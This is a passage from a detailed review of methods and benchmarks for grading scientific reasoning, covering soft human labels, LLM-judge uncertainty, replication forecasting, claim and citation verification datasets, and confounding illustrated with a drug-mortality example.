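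A model that Chen and colleagues trained on these ratings reached a correlation of 0.63 with them on new pairs, close to the 0.70 that a fresh set of human ratings achieved. A version given only the hypothesis still reached 0.41, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a hidden bias in the dataset's hypotheses. Some correlation would be expected even without such a bias, because the workers gave probabilities, and a claim that is plausible without any evidence usually stays plausible with it. A grader trained on such ratings would therefore learn partly to recognise plausible claims rather than to weigh evidence.

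An average of 50% can mean that everyone was unsure, or that half were certain one way and half the other. Telling these apart takes many more labels per item. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items to build the ChaosNLI dataset. They chose 3,113 of these items because only three of the five original labelers had agreed. The majority label among the new labels differed from the original one for 25% of the items from one source dataset and 32% of those from the other.

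Two of their examples show how a three-to-two vote among five labelers can change when 100 new people label the same item. In the first, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five labelers said this definitely followed, but 93 of the 100 new labelers said it might or might not be true. The original label was wrong because the sample was small, and more labels corrected it. In the second, a person glides under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The new labels split 50 to 50, and another hundred would probably split about evenly too. When Nie and colleagues gave a sample of items to a second panel of 100 people, the proportions were close to those of the first panel. The models they tested, all from 2020 or earlier, produced proportions far from the human ones. Model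 accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

A soft label keeps these proportions instead of a single verdict, so a grader loses marks for being certain that the parachutist is falling to safety. But the proportion of people who accept a claim is not its degree of support. If 100 experts all give a claim a probability of 0.7 but have to answer yes or no, they will all say yes, and the soft label will be 1.0. The soft label will be 0.7 if 70 of them are certain the claim is true and 30 are certain it is false. A researcher can avoid this confusion by asking each expert for a probability and keeping the whole spread of answers.

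Soft labels make sense when both camps have a defensible reading, but they don't always. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) covers sentences such as "she began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing action. Annotators disagreed because it was difficult to imagine a different scenario, and typically only one of the labels was correct. The drug X step is similar. If three graders out of ten think to ask how doctors chose the patients and mark the step down, the other seven have missed something, and a soft label of 70% support would preserve their mistake. One way to tell an oversight from a defensible disagreement is to show the graders each other's reasons. If the seven change their minds, the disagreement was an oversight. Otherwise, they may have different background beliefs about how hospitals allocate drugs, and the spread is worth keeping.

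### Two kinds of uncertainty in a model's grade

A language-model judge can be uncertain about a step because experts would disagree about it, or because the judge doesn't know what experts would say. Buying more expert labels helps only with the second problem. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two. The judge first predicts how a pool of experts would divide between the possible labels. A small statistical model, fitted to labels already collected, works out how many real labels the prediction is worth and combines it with the labels in hand. The total uncertainty about the next label is then a sum:

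> total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + ignorance of how the experts divide

For example, suppose the best estimate is that experts divide evenly between "supported" and "unsupported". The total uncertainty is then one bit, no matter how many labels the estimate is based on. If it is based on the equivalent of 5 labels, 0.13 of that bit comes from not knowing how experts actually divide. With the equivalent of 55 labels, only 0.013 does, and another label would add almost no information. A rule that sends the steps with the highest total uncertainty to experts treats the two cases alike.

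Lail tried this on the 3,113 ChaosNLI sentence pairs with an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, as the judge. The judge's predictions missed the true proportions by three times as much as sampling error would explain, while its average stated confidence was above 90 out of 100. Lail then chose a tenth of the items for further human labels. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, almost as much, and needs no model. The judge's predictions were about as informative as five labels on nearly every pair, so ignorance depended almost entirely on label counts.

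The method also treats the experts' opinions as the truth. If every expert overlooks the same source of confounding, a judge who predicts their verdict perfectly has zero error by this measure.

### Forecasting replications

A replication tests the same question with new data, so it can contradict the experts. The largest recent set comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, which began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE's 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 of those papers. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant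 result with the same pattern as the original, 49% of the papers replicated. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

The replication success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 criteria for success. The lowest rate came from requiring the original estimate to fall within the replication's margin of error. The highest came from pooling the original and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for its own replication. A grader's score can therefore change with the definition of success.

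SCORE used two methods to collect human forecasts for 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded contracts whose value depended on whether a claim replicated, so a price of 0.6 meant a forecast of 60%. In repliCATS, small groups held structured discussions of a claim, and the project combined their estimates mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Both methods had a median AUROC of 0.76. The markets classified 73% of claims correctly and the groups 68%, and the best variants of the two methods reached 76% and 78%. With so few claims, these are rough estimates. For example, 27 correct answers out of 37 are compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 85%. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about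 three-quarters of the time across 132 replications.

It is less clear that such forecasters are judging the reasoning. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) made forecasts for 70 studies from earlier replication projects without reading any of the arguments. They used only the p-value of each original result (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect), the typical pattern of results in the field and the replicators' rules for choosing a sample size. Their Brier score was 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets on the same studies and 0.25 for giving every claim a probability of 0.5. The first two scores are nearly equal, and the markets did better in one of the three fields, but a grader can evidently match a market of academics without assessing any steps in the reasoning.

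Machine forecasts of replication were poor at first but have improved. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that SCORE's three automated systems could not separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The Center for Open Science then ran a three-round public competition and gave teams earlier replication results to train on.

| Round | Claims | Teams with a Brier score better than 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
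|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUROC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and that the top second-round models matched or beat earlier attempts on the same claims, depending on the comparison. The table somewhat overstates performance because it uses each team's best entry, which nobody could have identified in advance. For the third round, the Center for Open Science drew claims from a different project, on health behaviour, in which 46% replicated, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds. The models still ranked claims fairly well, but their most confident forecasts were too high, perhaps because the teams had tuned them to the earlier replication rates. Before the final round, the Center for Open Science had said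 that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of assessing research.

### What one failed replication shows

Suppose a grader gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and a replication then fails. Even if the claim is false, that is weak evidence about the grader, because one in five of a calibrated grader's claims at 0.8 are false. The claim may also still be true. Vu and Faridani estimate that a result in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has a one-in-four chance of reaching significance again in a study of the same size, mainly because results that barely reach significance tend to overstate the true effect. Before the replication, the probability that the true effect is close to zero is 0.16. A failure raises it to 0.21, a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favour of a near-zero effect, and a success lowers it to 0.02, a Bayes factor of roughly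 9 against one.

Larger replications are more informative, but less so than their stated power suggests. The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Suppose the original correlation was 0.25 and the true one is 0.10, the typical figures in SCORE. A replication with a 99.6% chance of detecting the first has only about a 44% chance of detecting the second. The claim that two things are related would then be true but fail to replicate more often than not. Forecasters who know they will be scored against replications should therefore state the probability of a successful replication, which can be far below the probability that the claim is true.

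The replication may also have tested a different claim. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about. If the result differs, people can reasonably disagree about whether the study was a replication.

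A successful replication can also add very little, for example when the gap in Study A appears again at a second hospital with the same prescribing habits. Replication shows whether the pattern recurs, but it tests the step from the pattern to a cause only if the new study is designed to rule out other explanations.

Reanalysis comes closer to testing the step itself, because the data stay the same and only the analyst changes. SCORE gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. This is a form of expert agreement, but the experts analyze the data instead of giving an opinion. Reanalysis is hard to do on a large scale, since SCORE found data available for only 24% of the 600 papers it checked.

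### Cases with a known answer

A programmer can simulate a hospital in which drug X has no effect. Mild cases die at a rate of 10% and severe cases at 40%, with or without the drug. Half of the patients who receive the drug are severe cases, compared with a fifth of the others. The death rates are then 25% and 16%, as in Study A, but the conclusion that the drug raises mortality is false by construction.

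Simulation can also supply the correct degree of support. Suppose the programmer creates 1,000 hospitals, and the drug is harmful in 500 of them. A gap like Study A's appears in 200 of those 500 hospitals and in 100 of the other 500. A grader who knows how the hospitals were generated, and sees only the gap, should give the conclusion a probability of 200/300, or 0.67. That is the right grade in all 300 hospitals with the gap, including the 100 where the conclusion is false. Experts can only estimate this number, and replicating a single study can't reveal it.

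Lail used the same idea to check whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be measured separately. The judge read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, whose true odds Lail knew, and predicted how each would roll. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the die. The judge's stated confidence was almost useless, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die, 0.4 after a weak hint, and 15 when the description was informative enough for nearly perfect predictions.

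Researchers can also write short vignettes with a known causal flaw, or ask the grader to predict the hidden result of a real experiment, as EDB-Bio does in biology. A real experiment keeps the complications of research, but it gives a single noisy result, with the same weaknesses as a replication. This test also works only if the grader hasn't seen the result, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the published literature.

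Simulated and planted cases leave out the hardest part of grading an empirical step, which is thinking of the possible causes. The designer of such a case has a complete list of them, which a doctor reading Study A doesn't have. The designer also decides how many steps are flawed, and this affects how often a grader's flags are correct. Suppose a grader flags 90% of flawed steps and 10% of sound ones. In a test where half the steps are flawed, 90% of its flags are correct. In a journal where one step in twenty is flawed, only 32% of the same grader's flags are correct.

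## Does the cited finding support the claim?

A grader checks whether Study A reports the drug X figures by comparing the sentence that cites it with the study itself. Researchers in natural language processing call this scientific claim verification. Current models are good at detecting when a source is irrelevant to a claim, but much worse at identifying how a partly relevant source falls short. Most datasets for testing them record only whether a text supports a claim, so even a perfect score would not establish whether the study justified its own conclusion.

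### Where SciFact's claims came from

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task together with SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 biomedical claims and 5,183 abstracts to check them against. The claims come from citation sentences, in which one paper describes what another found. Annotators rewrote these sentences as short claims, each about a single finding, without seeing the cited abstract, so they could not copy its wording.

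This procedure yields few false claims, since a source usually supports a sentence that cites it. An expert therefore wrote negations of existing claims, avoiding obvious cues such as "not". To check whether the wording still revealed the labels, Wadden and colleagues trained a model on the claims alone. It labelled 44.5% correctly, hardly better than giving every claim the most common label. The best model that was also given the evidence labelled 81.9% correctly.

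A different annotator then read each claim beside the cited abstract and labelled the pair "supports", "refutes" or "no information". For either of the first two labels, the annotator also marked as evidence the smallest set of sentences from which an expert could reasonably infer the claim. No set needed more than three sentences. When annotators labelled 232 claim-abstract pairs a second time, kappa was 0.75 for the labels and 0.71 for the choice of sentences.

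Requiring evidence sentences makes a lucky guess less likely to earn credit. Under the stricter of the two scoring rules for abstracts, a system gets credit only if its label is right and the sentences it picks, at most three, include one complete set of evidence sentences. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. Under this rule, the first system scored 0.73 when it was given the right abstracts and 0.47 when it had to find them.

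Scores on the labels have risen since. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) cites a fine-tuned model with a weighted F1 of 0.88 on a version of SciFact created by the model's developers. That version is easier because it supplies the evidence.

Searching a realistic amount of literature is harder. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) searched 500,000 abstracts for evidence on 279 SciFact claims. Annotators could not read every abstract, so they checked the 732 pairs of claim and abstract to which four existing systems gave the highest confidence scores. Only about a third of these pairs contained evidence. Systems that had scored 0.68 to 0.73 on the original task scored 0.36 to 0.52 on this one.

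### Altered claims and altered evidence

False claims in real life are seldom simple negations of true ones, which is a problem for datasets that create false claims by negation. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) points out that HealthVer, a dataset of claims about COVID-19, avoids this problem by collecting both its true and false claims from real life. Most other dataset designers still create their own false claims.

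*SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extended the task to tables and charts. Computer science graduate students wrote true claims about papers in their own fields, each requiring at least one table or chart to check, then introduced factual errors to make false versions. About half of the 3,000 claims are true. The best of the 21 models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 77.7% correctly, compared with 93.8% for two experts who checked 40 of the claims. None of the models came out after May 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

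Editing a claim can leave traces in its wording or make it less plausible, so a model may do well without reading the evidence, as Chen and colleagues' hypothesis-only model did. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that removed this shortcut by altering the evidence and keeping the claims exactly as 180 published papers had worded them. Annotators changed numbers in tables, swapped column names, flipped graphs or exchanged legend labels until the claim no longer held. This gave 863 supported and 770 refuted items. For the other 93 claims, nobody found an alteration that was both logical and challenging.

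The main score, pair accuracy, counts a pair as correct only if the system accepts the claim with the original evidence and rejects it with the altered version. Two teams reached 98.1%, one of them with some human review. But the six top-ranked systems all used the fact that every pair contains one supported and one refuted item, typically by comparing the two versions. Knowing this raises the accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 50%. A referee cannot make such a comparison, because a paper has only one version of each table.

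The best system that judged every item separately got 86.5% of single items right and had a pair accuracy of 73.8%, close to the roughly 75% that independent errors would produce (0.865 squared). The two leading teams also tested their systems on the development set without the pairing. One system's score fell from 95.7% to 74.4%, and the other's fell from 94.3% to 82.7%.

In *SciLens*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to improve single judgments with a system that splits a claim into its empirical parts and ties each part to particular cells, axes or legend entries. The system accepts the claim only if every central part holds. With a fairly small open model, pair accuracy on the development set rose from 54.8% to 63.1%. Most of the gain came from figures, where the plain model had often matched a line or bar to the wrong label.

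### Missing and mixed evidence

A source that doesn't address a claim gives no reason to reject it. SciFact has a separate label for this case, but SciVer and SciClaimEval do not. The SciVer prompt told models to call a claim incorrect if there was missing evidence or ambiguity, and SciLens rejects a claim if the relevant part of a figure is unreadable. In SciClaimEval, an annotator could produce a "refuted" item by deleting a row from a table, which would leave the claim unsupported but not contradicted.

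A model with this habit will reject too many claims in open research. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) built ProClaim-eval from five databases in biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. Its 718 labels reflect expert consensus rather than any one passage. For example, the claim that an object is a planet orbiting a given star is labelled "support" if astronomers have confirmed the planet, and "refute" if they later found it to be a false positive.

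Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 406 of the biology claims, each using one abstract that experts had linked to it, and agreed with the label 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from a search engine, agreement fell to 52.2%. In both tests it labeled too many claims as refuted because it treated a failure to find support as evidence against them, which is usually weak evidence. If nine out of ten abstracts on a protein would omit a particular interaction even if it were real, its absence from one abstract has a Bayes factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, against the interaction.

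ProClaim-eval lets a system abstain by answering "uncertain", but no claim has that as its correct label, and abstaining scores the same as an error. On the 85 claims from nuclear physics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a search tool abstained on 95%, agreed with the label on 5% and was almost never wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 7%, agreed on 31% and was wrong on 62%. Gemini scores far higher on the official measure. If "uncertain" counts as a probability of 0.5 and the other answers as 0 or 1, the ranking reverses, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.24 for Claude and 0.64 for Gemini.

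On the nuclear physics claims, the best system was Ai and colleagues' own ProClaim, which agreed with 52% of the labels. Always answering "support" would have matched 91%, because 77 of the 85 claims are true. On the other four subsets, the labels are better balanced and the best agreement ranged from 70% to 86%. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, ProClaim and a claim checker called FIRE each came first on one of these four.

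Evidence can also address a claim without settling it. CliniFact, described in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, contains 1,970 pairs of a claim about a clinical trial and an abstract, each labeled "evidence", "inconclusive" or "not enough information". One claim is that cilostazol is no worse than aspirin at preventing strokes. A trial that counted strokes under both drugs but found no clear difference between them would still be useful to anyone pooling the results of several trials, while an abstract that never mentions strokes would not.

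Researchers can easily give up the distinction between the two cases for convenience. In November 2026, Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues merged part of SciFact with CliniFact to compare small open models. They dropped all 383 inconclusive claims, 19% of CliniFact, because their system could answer only "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The best model, Qwen3 8B, had a macro-F1 of 0.79 on the remaining claims. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the merged set, the "contradict" claims all come from SciFact and the "not enough evidence" claims all come from CliniFact. The models were not trained on this set, so they could not have learned this pattern, but a model fine-tuned on it could score well partly by recognising which dataset a claim came from.

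The same study tested a cautious rule that accepted a verdict only if a smaller entailment model agreed, and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". Qwen3's score fell to 0.74 because the entailment model often overturned correct answers. The entailment model alone scored 0.32, partly because of how the researchers turned its outputs into verdicts. They converted the outputs into shares for support and contradiction that add up to 1, and had the model answer "not enough evidence" only if both shares were below 0.52. It could therefore give that answer only when the share for support was between 0.48 and 0.52, although half of the test claims have that label. The researchers had chosen the threshold on a set of claims that included none with that label.

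Studies can also disagree about a claim. Of the 81 claims in SciFact-Open with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had one that supported the claim and another that refuted it. Each abstract keeps its own label, with no overall verdict on the claim. Wadden and colleagues had avoided such verdicts from the start because they thought an accurate one requires a team of experts to review the literature systematically.

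| Dataset | Source does not address the claim | Evidence is mixed or inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | "No information" | Does not occur |
| SciFact-Open | "Not enough information" | Each abstract keeps its own label |
| SciVer | No label; prompt favours "refuted" | No label |
| SciClaimEval | No label; may count as "refuted" | No label |
| CliniFact | "Not enough information" | "Inconclusive" |
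| ProClaim-eval | Systems may abstain, at the cost of an error | Curators' records give one verdict |

### What a "supports" label leaves out

In one of SciFact's own examples, an association is enough to support a causal claim. The claim that bariatric surgery improves the resolution of diabetes is labeled "supports" based on a sentence reporting "strong associations" between the surgery and the end of the disease, with a hazard ratio of 9.29 (95% confidence interval 6.84 to 12.62). The reasoning given is that a ratio reliably above 1 indicates improvement. The interval makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the patients who had surgery differed in other ways from those who didn't. By this standard, Study A would probably support "drug X raises mortality".

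The labels can be equally lenient about a claim's scope. SciFact-Open includes the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals. An abstract reporting that women with gynaecological cancers live longer if treated at teaching centres is labelled as supporting the whole claim. For 206 pairs of claims and abstracts, annotators compared the scope of the claim with that of the evidence. The two differed in 44% of cases, most often because the evidence was narrower. These differences explained many of the conflicts between abstracts. For example, most of the abstracts on alcohol and cancer contradicted the claim that drinking lowers the risk of cancer, but one found a lower risk of thyroid cancer.

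The annotators also rewrote the claim in each of those pairs to match the evidence. For example, they changed the claim about teaching hospitals to one about gynaecological cancer care. A rewritten claim is more useful to an author than a verdict because it shows what the source supports. It would also let a developer test whether a model can make the same correction, a skill similar to detecting overstatement.

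SciLens deliberately does not require a table to support the explanation in a claim. A table can show that a method came first without showing why, so the system treats a stated reason as background and checks it only for contradictions. It would accept "method A wins because it uses more data" if A had the highest number and nothing in the table contradicted the reason. This is sensible for checking tables, but the grade does not measure whether the evidence supports the causal step.

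None of these labels reflects the quality of the study. A report on five patients and a trial with 5,000 count equally if their abstracts contain the same finding. Wadden and colleagues drew SciFact's cited papers from well-regarded journals and left assessing the strength of different sources to future work. SciFact-Open dropped the journal filter.

### How often citations are wrong

Authors often misreport the papers they cite. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers had checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. A "quotation" here is any use of a source to support a statement, whether or not it repeats the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.1% to 20.0%. About half of the errors were major, meaning that the source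 seriously failed to support the statement. Rates vary so widely between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

There is no sign of improvement since the 1980s, although the headline figures might give that impression. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate at 25.4%. But many of the underlying studies divided errors by the number of references, which overstates the rate because authors often use one reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this in the same 28 studies, the figure fell to 17.0%.

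These rates depend on what counts as an error. The total includes citing a review for a finding that first appeared elsewhere, which credits the wrong source but does not necessarily make the statement false. However, raters mostly agree, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported one.

### Six grades of citation

He, Wu and colleagues published a finer scheme in *Understanding before verifying* (August 2026). Three experts applied it to 1,444 citations in library and information science, with a kappa of 0.75. The examples below use imaginary papers that cite Study A, which found death rates of 25% and 16% in one hospital.

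| Category | The cited paper | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | is on another topic | Coffee lowers blood pressure | Major error |
| Peripheral | is on a related topic but does not discuss the claim | Drug X shortens hospital stays | Major error |
| Misreported | discusses the claim, but the citing author gets a value or interpretation wrong | 35% of patients given drug X died in this hospital | Major error |
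| Contradicted | states the opposite | Patients given drug X died less often in this hospital | Major error |
| Partially supported | supports some of the claim, but not its full scope or strength | Patients given drug X die more often in every hospital | Minor error |
| Accurate | supports the claim in full | Patients given drug X died more often in this hospital | Accurate |

If several categories apply, the labeler picks the one nearest the top. He et al. intend this order to put the most serious error first, but the order is debatable, because a source that states the opposite is evidence against the claim, while an unrelated source provides no evidence.

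The boundary between major and minor errors also differs from the one in medicine. In an example from Baethge and Jergas, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. They call this error minor, but under He and colleagues' definitions it is a misreported value and therefore major. Error rates from the two traditions can't be compared until somebody regrades one set by the rules of the other.

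He and colleagues also built a system to assign the three grades. They reasoned that a citing sentence is often a poor search query because it mixes the source's findings with the citing author's comments. A language model, GPT-5-mini, first cuts the sentence down to the part the citation should cover, then rephrases that part to begin with "The study" and joins its assertions with "and". It then picks up to ten relevant sentences from the full text of the cited paper, and a separate classifier compares them with the claim.

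All 18 classifiers improved. The average macro-F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for nine smaller models trained on the task, and from 0.47 to 0.56 for nine language models used without such training. The best fully automatic score was 0.69. GPT-5-mini reached 0.75 with claims and evidence prepared by people, so it often chose the wrong grade even when given the right sentences. These scores come from only 144 test citations.

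Most of the gain came from better evidence. The smaller classifiers did as well with sentences that the language model had found using the rewritten claim as with sentences chosen by people. Giving the classifiers the rewritten claim to judge made much less difference. This suggests that developers should improve the search for evidence before they improve the final judgment. Checking one citation this way costs just over one US cent, mainly because the model has to process the whole cited paper.

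The rewriting step can hide overgeneralisation, one of the faults that "partially supported" should catch, because the model is instructed to remove generalisations that the citing author has added. If a paper cites Study A for the claim that drug X kills patients everywhere, the model may reduce this to a statement about one hospital, and the classifier would then find the citation accurate.

### Nine ways to get a citation wrong

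*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts citation errors by type instead of severity. Four types concern surface details: a wrong number, a reversed finding, a wrong name or term, and a "tortured phrase" (a garbled version of a standard expression). Another four require more understanding of the source. In these, the citing author broadens a finding too far, narrows it too far, adds something the source does not cover, or makes a claim for which the source has no evidence. The ninth type is "other".

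Their dataset, VeriCite, contains 1,453 citations, of which 504 are correct. Annotators labelled some distorted citations from an earlier dataset and wrote others themselves by altering correct ones. In November 2026 the researchers reported results for eight models.

| Task | Best macro-F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among nine error types and "correct" | 0.60 | Qwen-3.5 397B, with reasoning |
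| Same answers, reduced to correct or incorrect | 0.97 | Qwen-3.6 35B, without reasoning |

GPT-6.1-sol scored slightly lower on the ten-way task, at 0.59. Letting a model reason before it answered raised its ten-way score by 0.13 on average but its two-way score by only about 0.01. With reasoning, F1 scores across models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for citations without any evidence, but only from 0.28 to 0.53 for findings broadened too far and from 0.19 to 0.43 for partial evidence.

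The high two-way score is partly due to the mix of errors in VeriCite. Citations with no evidence make up 45% of the incorrect ones, and only 25 items in the set have partial evidence. Incorrect citations are also rarer in practice than in VeriCite. For a checker that flags 95% of incorrect citations and 5% of correct ones, about 97% of flags would be right on VeriCite, but only 80% would be right at medicine's error rate of 17%.

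Some of the models' failures are disagreements about how strict to be. In one case, a source listed 1,593 annotations for a new dataset and 1,315 for an older one, and the citing sentence claimed 300 more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated a difference of 278 and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation, but the official label is "numeric error". Many readers would accept the approximation too. Qwen-3.6-Plus made a judgment that is harder to defend when it identified "device learning" in place of "machine learning" but dismissed it as a minor typo. People don't always agree on these error types either. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.76 on 15 citations from one source and 0.63 on 49 from the other.

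### One citation under two schemes

Liu and colleagues reproduce a citation from a real biomedical paper that only partly supports its claim. The claim is that most studies had focused on the prevalence of high body-mass index (BMI) and had associated it with a greater risk of coronary heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer. The cited source is a pooled analysis of 97 studies, with 1.8 million participants, on how BMI affects heart disease and stroke. According to the researchers who found the error, the analysis does not examine cancer.

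In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the citation's type depends on whether the source gives enough information to judge the unsupported part of the claim. The analysis does not examine cancer, so the type is "partial evidence". If it had linked BMI to one kind of cancer and the authors had written "cancer", they would have broadened a finding too far. When the scheme is reduced to two labels, the citation is incorrect, as is another real citation from the same collection, in which a paper on electronic devices cites a study of moth pheromones.

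In He and colleagues' scheme, the labeler first isolates what the source should support, perhaps as "The study associates high BMI with coronary heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer." This step might drop the remark about what most studies have done, even though a single pooled analysis could hardly support it. Working down the list, the labeler then finds that the analysis is neither unrelated to the claim nor in conflict with it. If the claim mentioned only cancer, the analysis would be peripheral and the error major. But "partially supported" requires only one clearly supported assertion, and the one about heart disease qualifies, so the error is minor.

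Under SciFact's rules, the sentence would be split into one claim per disease, which avoids the choice. The claims about heart disease and stroke would get "supports", and the claim about cancer would get "no information". The grade for diabetes depends on how much the grader reads. Liu and colleagues print only the title of the analysis as evidence, and it mentions heart disease and stroke, so on the title alone the source covers two of the four diseases. It covers three if the full paper also supports the link with diabetes, which the researchers who found the error did not dispute.

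High BMI does raise the risk of several cancers, so the claim is probably true, but a grader should still mark the citation down.

### From a real finding to a false claim

The reverse problem is an accurate citation of a bad inference. If Study A concludes that drug X raises mortality, anyone who repeats that conclusion has cited it accurately under both schemes. The error is in Study A's step from the death rates to the conclusion, so comparing the citing paper with Study A cannot reveal it.

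Missci, a 2024 dataset, gets closer to that step. It starts from false claims that rest on real scientific findings and reconstructs the fallacy that connects the findings to the claims. For the drug X argument, the reconstruction would supply the hidden premise that the two groups of patients were otherwise alike. Stating the premise shows a reader what to check, which a label such as "partially supported" does not.

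A 2025 successor, Missci-Plus, pairs false health claims with the passages they misrepresent and has models classify the fallacies. Liu and colleagues report that language models struggled with the task, though the models tested are now at least a year old.

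## Is the causal conclusion warranted?

Even if a paper cites Study A accurately, whether the study shows that drug X raises mortality depends largely on how doctors chose whom to treat. Language models handle such questions fairly well when someone points out the problem, but otherwise they often overlook it. Some models also reject causal claims that the evidence warrants.

### Drug X by severity

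Suppose Study A had 1,000 patients, and their records show how ill each one was.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given drug X | 120 of 400 died (30%) | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 125 of 500 died (25%) |
| Not given drug X | 40 of 100 died (40%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) | 80 of 500 died (16%) |

The drug looks harmful overall, but the treated patients did better in both severity groups. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated patients.

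Standardisation removes the imbalance by giving both groups the same mix of patients. Half of the 1,000 patients were severe cases, so each severity group gets a weight of one half:

> With drug X: (0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 5%) = 17.5%
>
> Without drug X: (0.5 × 40%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 25%

The drug now appears to prevent 7.5 deaths per 100 patients (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 13.4). The size of the benefit depends on the mix of patients. With the treated patients' mix, the estimated death rate is 25% with the drug and 34% without it. With the untreated patients' mix, the rates are 10% and 16%.

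Comparing patients within severity groups isn't always right, though. Suppose a lottery had assigned the drug and doctors had recorded severity a week later. The same table would then most naturally suggest that the drug had made many mild cases severe, and comparing 25% with 16% would correctly measure its effect. Because the numbers are the same in both situations, a grader has to know when the doctors recorded severity and how they chose whom to treat.

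### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) uses these levels to organise a set of test cases. The question about drug X is different at each level.

- Association: how often do patients who received the drug die? In Study A, 25% did.
- Intervention: how many would die if doctors gave the drug to everyone? The answer is 17.5% if the adjustment for severity is sufficient.
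- Counterfactual: would a particular patient who took the drug and died have lived without it?

Even a perfect trial can leave open whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the drug. If 17.5% of patients die with the drug and 25% die without it, the drug may have saved 7.5% and killed nobody, or it may have saved 25% and killed a different 17.5%. The share of deaths among treated patients that the drug caused could therefore be anything from none to all.

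A grader can quickly check a claim by comparing its level with the level its method can reach. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) did this for 185 claims from research on the inner workings of neural networks. The wording of 53.5% of them allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported.

### Four ways an association can mislead

- Confounding, as in Study A, comes from a common cause. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both, the stock example behind the title of *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025).
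- Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is really the cause. In a scenario from *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), firms that adopt AI agents hold fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they wanted to cut meetings.
- Selection bias arises when the way cases get into the data depends on factors related to both the supposed cause and the outcome. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a player designs drones but sees damage only on those that survive. A working antenna gives a drone's position away to the enemy, so survivors tend to have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna looks sensible and makes losses worse.
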